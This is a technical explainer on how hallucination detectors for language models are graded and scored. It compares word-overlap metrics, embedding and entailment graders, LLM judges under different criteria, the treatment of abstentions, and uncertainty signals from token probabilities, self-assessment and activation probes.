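Examples work better because they show the model the format. For Mistral on NQ-Open, five examples cut the gap between the two graders from 31 percentage points to 15. For Llama, the gap fell from 19 points to 1, mostly because the judge's figure fell by 14 points. Llama's refusals rose from 139 to 692 of the 3,610 questions, an increase large enough to account for the fall in the judge's figure.

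On SQuAD with examples, ROUGE-L marked 22.0 per cent of Llama's answers correct, compared with 18.3 per cent for the judge, so it must have marked at least some answers correct that the judge marked wrong. Brief answers remove the penalty for extra words, but they don't prevent errors like "23 episodes".

Asking for brevity can also change whether the model is right. In another experiment by Janiak and colleagues, the judge accepted 69.7 per cent of answers when the prompt asked for brevity and 60.4 per cent when it asked for detail. Results from brief answers may therefore not apply to a chatbot that answers in full paragraphs.

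### Listing more accepted answers

Another fix is to add synonyms and alternative spellings to the reference. Bulian and colleagues measured the benefit on SQuAD, where each question has about three reference answers. Using all of them instead of one raised the average F1 of each of three systems by about 7.5 points.

Researchers can collect such aliases automatically from a database of people, places and things. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that these databases rarely contain numbers or common phrases, and an entry may be worded differently from the reference. They also tested hand-written patterns, each matching several forms of an answer, on 444 older questions. Scoring with the patterns gave almost the same ranking of systems as human grading, but underestimated the systems' accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

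Adding "elevation" to the list of aliases would fix the map question for that one answer, but no list of reasonable length would cover everything a topographic map shows. Aliases also don't help with the sentence about Jane Austen, which already contains the reference answer and fails because of its length.

### Using recall instead of F1

Recall ignores extra words, so the Jane Austen sentence gets full marks. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness*, recall had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human verdicts, compared with 0.47 for F1 and 0.46 for ROUGE-L. GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.67. The choice of metric also changed which model scored higher. On a dataset of questions from Google searches, FiD, a system trained on that dataset, beat GPT-3.5 on F1 by 53.9 to 16.2, but GPT-3.5 beat FiD on recall by 58.0 to 54.5.

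The idea is old. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* describes Qaviar, a program that graded answers by recall and matched human judges 93 to 95 per cent of the time. But 85 per cent of the 37,927 responses were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have matched the judges 85 per cent of the time. About one in nine of the responses that contained every word of the reference was wrong.

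A stricter version accepts an answer only if it contains the whole reference as a continuous phrase. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, found that this rejects many correct answers. Under this rule, GPT-4 scored 61.8 per cent on Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ-Open, while human graders gave it 78.8 per cent. On TriviaQA, the figures were 82.1 and 90.2 per cent.

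Researchers still use containment rules. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports a containment score alongside exact match because some references begin with a preposition that correct answers leave out. If the reference is "in Paris" and the answer is "Paris", a rule that looks for the answer inside the reference would accept it, but a rule that looks for the whole reference inside the answer would reject it.

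The main weakness of recall is that it gives a full score to lists of guesses that include the correct answer. If the reference answer is "Portugal", "Spain, France or Portugal" gets full recall, and so does "Not Portugal". F1 gives long lists a low score, but short ones can still pass. With a one-word reference, five one-word guesses that include the correct one pass a threshold of 0.3.

Wei and colleagues wrote SimpleQA's grading rule to prevent these errors. An answer is correct only if it contains the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it. One of their examples asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". The rule marks "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" incorrect, although its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5. A correct reply that names Weghorst and adds the minutes of his goals has an F1 of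 only about 0.3. Counting shared words can't detect a contradiction, so Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT as the grader.

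## Grading answers by meaning

A grader that compares meanings should accept "elevation" when the reference answer is "relief", but reject "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". Some graders measure how similar the answer and the reference are, others estimate whether one supports the other, and LLM judges follow written instructions. The grading standard matters as much as the method, because an answer can be true without matching the reference.

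### Embedding similarity

BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the precision, recall and F1 of ROUGE but replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. The program compares two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ and a reference with tokens r₁ to rₘ,

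precision = the average, over all aᵢ, of the highest cos(aᵢ, rⱼ) for any rⱼ,

recall = the average, over all rⱼ, of the highest cos(aᵢ, rⱼ) for any aᵢ.

When answers are graded by meaning, "elevation" gets credit if the reference answer is "relief", but "23" also gets credit if the reference is "24", because numbers appear in similar contexts. Even unrelated texts can score high. In tests by Valjakka and colleagues, the best threshold for separating hallucinated answers from others was 0.84 or 0.85 on a scale that ends at 1.

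Other graders use a single embedding for each whole text. Valjakka and colleagues cite two examples from 2024. Duan and colleagues accepted answers with a similarity above 0.5, and Chen and colleagues required one above 0.9.

### Entailment models and AlignScore

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to imply the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. To grade an answer, a program enters the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. It accepts the answer if the probability of entailment reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

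Requiring the reference to imply the answer should catch "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", but it handles additions badly. "Portugal" does not imply "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon". On its own, it doesn't even imply "Fado is the national music of Portugal", because a single word isn't a statement about fado. Requiring the answer to imply the reference instead would allow the detail about Lisbon, but it would also allow any false detail.

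AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, extends the idea to longer texts. It uses one model, trained on data from several tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and fact-checking, to score how well one text supports another. It splits the supporting text into chunks and the text under test into sentences, then averages each sentence's best score against any chunk. One false sentence among ten therefore has a limited effect on the overall score.

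Comparing meanings this way doesn't always grade answers better than counting words. Janiak and colleagues tested how well several metrics separated the answers GPT-4o mini accepted from those it rejected, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than with people. When the prompt gave no example answers, ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.878 on Llama's answers and 0.825 on Mistral's. BERTScore had 0.769 and 0.730, and SummaC, an entailment method for summaries, had about 0.78 on both. With five examples in the prompt, one metric, a model trained to rate text called UniEval, beat ROUGE on Llama's answers by 0.933 to 0.921.

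### What a judge prompt contains

An LLM judge's prompt needs at least the question, the reference answer, the answer to be graded and the permitted verdicts. Janiak and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini four worked examples before each answer and asked for "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Their prompt doesn't define "correct", so the examples are the only guide to the standard. In one, the reference answer is "Robert Downey Jr." and a full sentence about his role as Iron Man counts as correct, which suggests that true additions are acceptable. The prompt also opens with an instruction to answer the question briefly, which seems to be left over from the prompt that produced the answers.

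Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for detectors, give the same judge model explicit rules. The prompt includes any source passage, a list of acceptable answers and, where the dataset has them, a list of known wrong answers. The judge writes a one-sentence reason and then chooses one of three labels:

- "correct" if the answer matches an acceptable one;
- "hallucination" if it matches a known wrong answer or adds fabricated facts;
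- "abstention" if the model says it does not know.

These rules leave some doubt about how to grade the answer "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon". It should pass because it matches an acceptable answer and contains nothing fabricated. But Li and colleagues also say their labels flag "unsupported content", and the reference does not support the part about Lisbon.

### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

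Valjakka and colleagues define the two criteria formally. Let R be the reference answers and a the answer under test. A label of 1 means that a is hallucinated, and 0 means that it is not.

- **Reference faithfulness:** y = 1 if a contains at least one claim that R does not support.
- **Factual correctness:** y = 1 if a contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or one that is specific, checkable and false.

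For the question about fado, with "Portugal" as the reference, the criteria disagree on one kind of answer:

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0 | 0 |
| Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon | 1 | 0 |
| Portugal, whose capital is Porto | 1 | 1 |
| Spain | 1 | 1 |

A true reference can't support a false claim, so any factually incorrect answer is also unfaithful to the reference. A grader that judged faithfulness perfectly in a test of factual correctness would therefore catch every hallucinated answer, and all its errors would be false alarms. A grader with many false alarms and almost no misses may be judging faithfulness instead of correctness.

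An answer can be factually correct without being useful. "Somewhere in southern Europe" contains no false claim, so it isn't hallucinated, but it doesn't name the country.

### A test on 900 answers

To find out which criterion graders apply in practice, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question.

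One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and searching the web if that did not settle a claim. They marked 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as not. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The first comparison covers graders that don't use a judge. "Best threshold" means the threshold that gave the highest kappa on these same answers, so kappa in those rows would probably be lower on new answers. Error counts are totals across all three models.

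| Grader | Kappa: Llama, Gemma, Mistral | False alarms (of 499) | Misses (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, best threshold | 0.403, 0.483, 0.412 | 48 | 197 |
| BERTScore, best threshold | 0.387, 0.486, 0.415 | 128 | 127 |
| Entailment, threshold 0.5 | 0.053, 0.025, 0.049 | 468 | 6 |
| Entailment, best threshold | 0.380, 0.217, 0.395 | 187 | 120 |

With the usual threshold, the entailment model flagged 94 per cent of the answers that the annotator had cleared. The faithfulness criterion predicts this pattern. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 helped, but no kappa reached 0.4.

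### Why ROUGE-L errs in both directions

ROUGE-L missed about half of the hallucinated answers in this test. In the human check by Janiak and colleagues, it caught nearly all hallucinated answers but also flagged many correct ones. The results differ because Janiak and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, while the best thresholds for Valjakka and colleagues were 0.06 for Llama, 0.07 for Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral.

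The answers were long, averaging 48 words in a sample of 138 that both annotators had cleared. A 48-word answer that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of 2/49, or 0.04. To pass a threshold of 0.3, it would have to contain a reference of at least nine words. Most correct answers to trivia questions would fail, which is why ROUGE-L flags too many answers at 0.3.

A threshold low enough to accept these answers also accepts almost anything else. At 0.03, one shared word is enough if the answer and reference total 66 words or fewer. Many TruthfulQA references are full sentences, so the shared word can be "the" or "is". On Mistral's answers, ROUGE-L gave only 6 false alarms at this threshold but missed 83 of 153 hallucinated answers.

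Valjakka and colleagues also chose thresholds using two-thirds of the answers and tested them on the remaining third. The kappas fell only slightly, to between 0.353 and 0.473. The main problem is therefore that no single threshold works well when correct answers are much longer than their references, not that the thresholds were poorly tuned.

### Changing the judge's criterion

Valjakka and colleagues then tested seven LLM judges with different prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination is any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and the judge must not use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, a true detail that is missing from the reference is not a hallucination, and the judge answers up to four yes-or-no questions.

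| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306, 0.240, 0.021 | 0.779, 0.766, 0.619 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530, 0.498, 0.194 | 0.756, 0.770, 0.626 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536, 0.592, 0.389 | 0.655, 0.686, 0.601 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712, 0.740, 0.693 | 0.764, 0.764, 0.706 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
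| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567, 0.463, 0.378 | 0.591, 0.623, 0.496 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313, 0.376, 0.213 | 0.483, 0.607, 0.428 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370, 0.227, 0.278 | 0.303, 0.470, 0.218 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

The kappas are again for answers by Llama, Gemma and Mistral, in that order.

GPT-5.4 changed most. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had cleared. It agreed with the annotator on 156 answers, or 52 per cent. A judge that flagged 297 answers at random would have agreed on about 51 per cent, so

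κ = (0.52 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.02.

With the factual-correctness prompt, it agreed on 243 answers (81 per cent), compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.619.

GPT-5.4 flagged unsupported claims, as the prompt told it to, so the first result alone does not show that it is a poor judge. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the same prompt less literally, so its judgments came closer to the human labels. Valjakka and colleagues did not determine why the two models differed.

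The two prompts also differ in length and layout. To separate the effect of these differences from that of the grading criterion, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short factual-correctness prompt and a long faithfulness prompt and ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, the short and long factual-correctness prompts had kappas of 0.714 and 0.739, compared with 0.409 and 0.305 for the faithfulness prompts. Most of the gain therefore came from the criterion, which the short factual-correctness prompt states in a couple of sentences.

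Another experiment tested whether extra detail was causing the false alarms. A language model took 138 answers that both annotators had cleared and cut each one to its core, deleting words but adding none. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the full answers but only 32 of the short ones. Extra detail therefore explains more than half of these false alarms.

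Every judge also missed more hallucinated answers with the factual-correctness prompt, perhaps because spotting a false detail that the reference doesn't mention takes knowledge the judge may lack. The annotators could search the web, but the prompt gave the judges only the reference to check against. Llama-3-8B missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers, although it had passed a simple six-case test of the same rules.

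Long answers were harder to grade. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5 per cent of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19 per cent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The prompt closely follows the annotators' own instructions, so the high kappas show only that a judge can apply this definition of hallucination, which other people might not choose.

### How to label "I don't know"

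Papers also disagree about how to grade abstentions. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. Li and colleagues label them separately and exclude them from AUROC. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) count them as truthful in *CHORD*, a detector meant to work on models it was not trained on, although four of the researchers also worked on OpenHalDet. The annotators for Valjakka and colleagues also treated "I am not sure" as not hallucinated.

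The choice can reverse a conclusion. Llama declined far more NQ-Open questions when Janiak and colleagues put examples in the prompt. Its hallucination rate depends on how those refusals count:

| Treatment of abstentions | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Count as hallucinated | 56.8% | 70.8% |
| Leave out | 55.1% | 63.9% |
| Count as not hallucinated | 52.9% | 51.6% |

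Adding examples to the prompt made Llama hallucinate much more often by the first count, but slightly less often by the last. The number of false answers hardly changed, because refusals rose about as much as correct answers fell.

How abstentions are graded also affects detectors' scores. If a model declines to answer a question every time it is asked, its replies all mean the same thing, so a detector that looks for variation will rate them as safe. That rating counts as an error if abstentions are graded as hallucinations, and as correct otherwise.

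Judges seem to recognise abstentions easily. In a test from *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a Gemini model sorted 200 replies into refusals and hallucinations, and its labels matched human labels on all 200. A benchmark could therefore record abstentions separately with little extra work, and readers could recalculate the results under any of the three rules.

### Do automatic metrics work across datasets?

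A metric that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied six types of metric on four datasets, using 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared some of the metrics with existing hallucination labels on BEGIN, a set of conversations in which replies must be based on a given text, and on HaluEval, which contains answers and dialogue from ChatGPT.

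| Metric | Measure | BEGIN, three subsets | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | weighted F1 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue | weighted F1 | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore against the source | PR-AUC | 0.43 to 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Q², which checks a reply by generating questions | PR-AUC | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
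| UniEval consistency | PR-AUC | 0.43 to 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Weighted F1 suits metrics that give yes-or-no results, and PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either, but the two scales aren't directly comparable. Critic did well on dialogue like its training data but did no better than guessing on HaluEval. GPT-4 was the only metric that stayed clearly above chance everywhere, though Critic beat it on two of the three BEGIN subsets. A combination of five metrics, including GPT-4, reached 0.96 on one BEGIN subset but only 0.42 on HaluEval dialogue.

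Agreement between metrics can be misleading. On two BEGIN subsets, the correct verdicts of BERTScore and UniEval overlapped by more than 80 per cent because both metrics flagged every reply as hallucinated, and most of the replies were.

Metrics also scored abstentions differently. Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low BERTScores but better scores from Critic and GPT-4. A researcher who didn't read the replies could reach opposite conclusions about how much Gemma hallucinated, depending on the metric.

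Kulkarni and colleagues did not report how well ROUGE-L agreed with the human labels, so their study doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have done better on these datasets.

### Checking a judge against people

Valjakka and colleagues recommend testing any automatic grader on a small set of human labels before relying on it. A practical procedure looks like this:

1. Write down the criterion and the treatment of abstentions, and give the annotators and the judge the same rules.
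2. Draw a random sample of the answers that the judge will grade, including some from every model and dataset.
3. Ask at least two people to label the sample independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Count false alarms and misses separately. Calculate the judge's kappa with the human labels and compare it with the annotators' kappa with each other.
5. Read the disagreements. After any change to the prompt, test the judge again on new answers.
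6. Repeat the study's main calculation with the human labels to see whether the conclusion changes.

*CheckerBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that write bug-finding programs, took a similar approach. Three annotators labelled 600 items without seeing the verdicts of the judge, Claude Opus 5. The judge matched the majority label on 556 items, with a kappa of 0.852.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with people. If they agree on 85 of 100 randomly chosen answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 92 per cent. The estimated miss rate is even less certain because it depends only on the hallucinated answers. If there are 30 of those and the judge misses three, one more miss would raise the rate from 10 to 13 per cent.

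Disagreements between judges and human annotators often follow a pattern. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed on 80.4 per cent of 521 bibliographic fields, for a kappa of 0.67. Excluding two types of field raised kappa to 0.84. One of these was the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier. The judge penalised a preprint's DOI more heavily than the annotator, who recognised it as another version of the same work. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

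Human labels can be wrong too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed cases in which language models disagreed with the original labels on summaries. When a model gave reasons and pointed to specific passages, the reviewers often sided with it.

Reviewing only the disagreements introduces a bias, however. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, reports a kappa of 0.91 between its judge and human labels on 138 responses. The annotators labelled the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every case where the judge disagreed, and the kappa uses their revised labels. Each revision in the judge's favour raises the kappa, while mistakes that the annotators and the judge share go unexamined. Also reporting the kappa from before the review would show how much the review changed it, and rechecking some of the cases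 where both agreed could reveal shared mistakes.

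## Measuring uncertainty from a single answer

A program can calculate several uncertainty scores from the token probabilities of one answer with almost no extra computation. Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is, or train a probe on its activations.

### Four scores from token probabilities

If an answer has L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, then

- sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L
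- perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L)
- mean token entropy = (H₁ + … + H_L) / L
- lowest token probability = the smallest of p₁, …, p_L

Here H is the entropy at one step, −Σ p(v) log p(v), where the sum runs over every token v the model could have written there and the logarithm is natural. Low probabilities, high perplexity and high entropy all indicate that the model is uncertain. A perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had given each token in the answer a probability of one half.

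Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not write. In Pesaranghader and Li's Bank of Canada example, the entropy is 0.90 whichever word the model writes. The perplexity of that word would be 1.67 for "raise", which has a probability of 0.6, and 10 for "hold", which has a probability of 0.1.

For a worked example with invented numbers, suppose a model answers the question about fado with "Fado comes from Portugal". Each word is one token, and the model considers only two or three words at each step:

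| Word written | Probability | Alternatives | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fado | 0.5 | The 0.3, It 0.2 | 1.03 |
| comes | 0.6 | is 0.4 | 0.67 |
| from | 0.9 | out 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Portugal | 0.9 | Spain 0.1 | 0.33 |

The sequence probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243, and the perplexity is 0.243^(−1/4) ≈ 1.42. The next table adds two one-word answers: "Portugal" from the same model, with a probability of 0.9, and "Spain" from a worse model that gives "Spain" 0.6 and "Portugal" 0.4.

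| Answer | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Fado comes from Portugal | 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Spain | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

Sequence probability and lowest token probability both make the correct sentence look less certain than the false answer "Spain". Adding a token can't raise either measure, so longer answers tend to look less certain whether or not they are true. Perplexity and mean token entropy divide by length, and in this example they make the false answer look least certain.

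Dividing by length can also hide an error. If the worse model follows "Spain" with nine words that each have a probability of 0.99, the perplexity drops from 1.67 to 1.06, which is better than the score for "Portugal". The lowest token probability stays at 0.6.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combined the mean token entropy with the highest token entropy to get the benefits of both. They convert each to the share of tokens in a calibration set whose entropy is no higher, then take the geometric mean of the two shares. On eight datasets, with an LLM judge as grader, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.79 for Llama 3 8B and 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. Perplexity alone had 0.57 to 0.78 and 0.60 to 0.75 respectively, so the choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice between these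 two scores. They also warn that their score is weaker on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which include most brief replies to trivia questions.

### Doubt about the fact and doubt about the wording

In the example, the model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.9 in both answers. The full-sentence answer looks less certain mainly because the model could have begun it in several good ways. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and "It's Paris".

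A correct answer in unusual words can therefore get both a high uncertainty score and a low ROUGE-L score, as Santilli and colleagues suggest. This could easily happen to the earlier reply "Fado belongs to the Portuguese, who regard it as their national music". If an overlap grader marks it wrong and perplexity flags it, the detector appears to have caught an error even though the answer is true.

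Semantic entropy reduces this problem, but it needs several sampled answers. Asking the model a follow-up question that it can answer with a single token takes less computation.

### P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested whether language models can judge their own answers, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The model can express its confidence through the same token whether its answer was "George Washington" or "George Washington was the first president".

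Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5. Twenty examples made it much better calibrated. When P(True) is well calibrated, answers that score 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. The examples improved AUROC less, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped with short answers, but less with code and maths problems. That version takes more computation than working from a single answer because the model has to generate several.

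P(True) still does well in recent tests. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 across eight settings.

The probability can be informative even when the model's reply is useless. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time. The gap between its raw scores for "yes" and "no" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Requiring a bigger gap before counting a reply as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

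### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 1. It requires only the model's text output, but it can be well calibrated and still be useless for detecting hallucinations. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that always states its overall accuracy. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time and always gives 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score.

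The Brier score is sensitive to both problems. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, were impossible to answer without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

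Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7 per cent of the questions right. If it had given a confidence of 82.7 per cent for every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence must have carried some information about which answers were right.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that token probabilities predicted correctness better than the confidence models stated as a number. Four models without extended reasoning answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. On one set, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 more than 98 per cent of the time. The multiple-choice format favours token probability, however, because each option is a single letter, so differences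 in wording can't affect its probability.

Kumaran later asked the same models whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore interprets stated confidence mainly as a sign of how likely the model is to stand by an answer.

Stated confidence is less reliable for small models and very hard tasks. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the answer is right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on 100 open conjectures in geometry. On average, the model estimated a 62 per cent chance of resolving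 each conjecture, but it resolved 10 per cent of them. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, and a constant estimate of 10 per cent would have scored about 0.09.

### How probes work

A model may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this information and stated confidence lie along nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations. Researchers can use a probe to find a direction that carries information about accuracy.

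At each of its layers, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, h₁ to h_d. These are the activations. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the standard formula for a linear probe,

P(hallucinated) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training finds the weights w₁ to w_d and leaves the language model unchanged:

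1. Put many questions to the model and save its activations at one layer and one token.
2. Have a grader mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit the weights so that the formula predicts those marks.
4. Test the probe on questions that it has not seen.

The token is often the last one in the answer, but it can also be the last one in the question, which lets the probe flag a likely hallucination before the model writes anything. Other probes score every token. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains such probes on long answers in which each named person, place or thing has its own label, so they can identify which detail is doubtful.

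Probes often do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained an early, similar method called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They retrained the whole model, along with an added output, on 30 sampled answers to each question. After training on TriviaQA alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853.

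A probe may also learn which questions are hard for any model. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the failure rate of five other models on the same item predicted errors better than a probe did, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 against 0.58 to 0.72. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that adding activations to prompt features improves prediction accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

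### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong labels with an uncertainty score. For each training question, they saved the activations from the model's greedy answer, sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, and computed the semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a linear probe to predict the group from the saved activations. Training requires no reference answers, and the trained probe can be used with a single answer or with the question alone.

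To check that the probe followed the model's uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

On datasets like those in training, semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness, with average differences under 3 AUROC points either way. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes were better by 8 to 11 points for short answers and 2 to 6 points for full sentences. They performed worse than methods that draw ten new answers for every question.

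The graders may explain part of that pattern. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers with SQuAD F1 and sentences with GPT-4, so the correctness probes were trained on word-overlap labels in the setting where they fell furthest behind. The models and answer lengths also differed, so the graders may not be the cause. Like semantic entropy itself, semantic entropy probes are also weak at detecting errors that a model repeats.

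### What a probe learns from ROUGE labels

A probe learns to predict whatever labels it is trained on. Suppose a training set has 80 true answers and 20 false ones, and every reference answer is one word long. In each group, half the answers are single words and half are full sentences. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5 marks all 50 sentences wrong because of their length, along with the 10 false single words.

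A probe that flags every answer written as a sentence and no others agrees with 90 of these 100 labels. But 40 of the 50 answers it flags are true, and it misses half of the false ones, so it classifies only 50 per cent of the answers correctly. Activations can easily carry information about an answer's length and format, so a probe is likely to learn this shortcut in training. A test that uses the same grader would not reveal the mistake.

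Villuri and colleagues found a similar effect when models wrote out logical conclusions. Probes had an AUROC of 0.856 with labels based on keyword overlap, but ten visible features of the answers, such as length and format, reached 0.870. The probes may have detected little more than the answers' appearance. When two LLM judges relabelled the answers strictly, the share marked correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent, and the best predictors changed.

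Santilli and colleagues trained one set of probes on an LLM judge's labels and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 0.5. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, but a full date that is one day off still counts as correct, so a probe trained on these labels learns to classify some wrong dates as correct.

Less systematic label errors also harm trained detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) corrupted 15 per cent of the training labels in several ways and found that the detectors performed worse even when the test labels were clean.

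### What access each score needs

| Score | Needed to score an answer | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | text | nothing |
| Sequence probability, perplexity, lowest token probability | probability of each written token | nothing |
| Mean token entropy | probabilities of all possible tokens, or an estimate from the likeliest | nothing |
| P(True) | probability of one token in a follow-up reply | graded examples, for good calibration |
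| Probe | activations | graded answers |
| Semantic entropy probe | activations | sampled answers |

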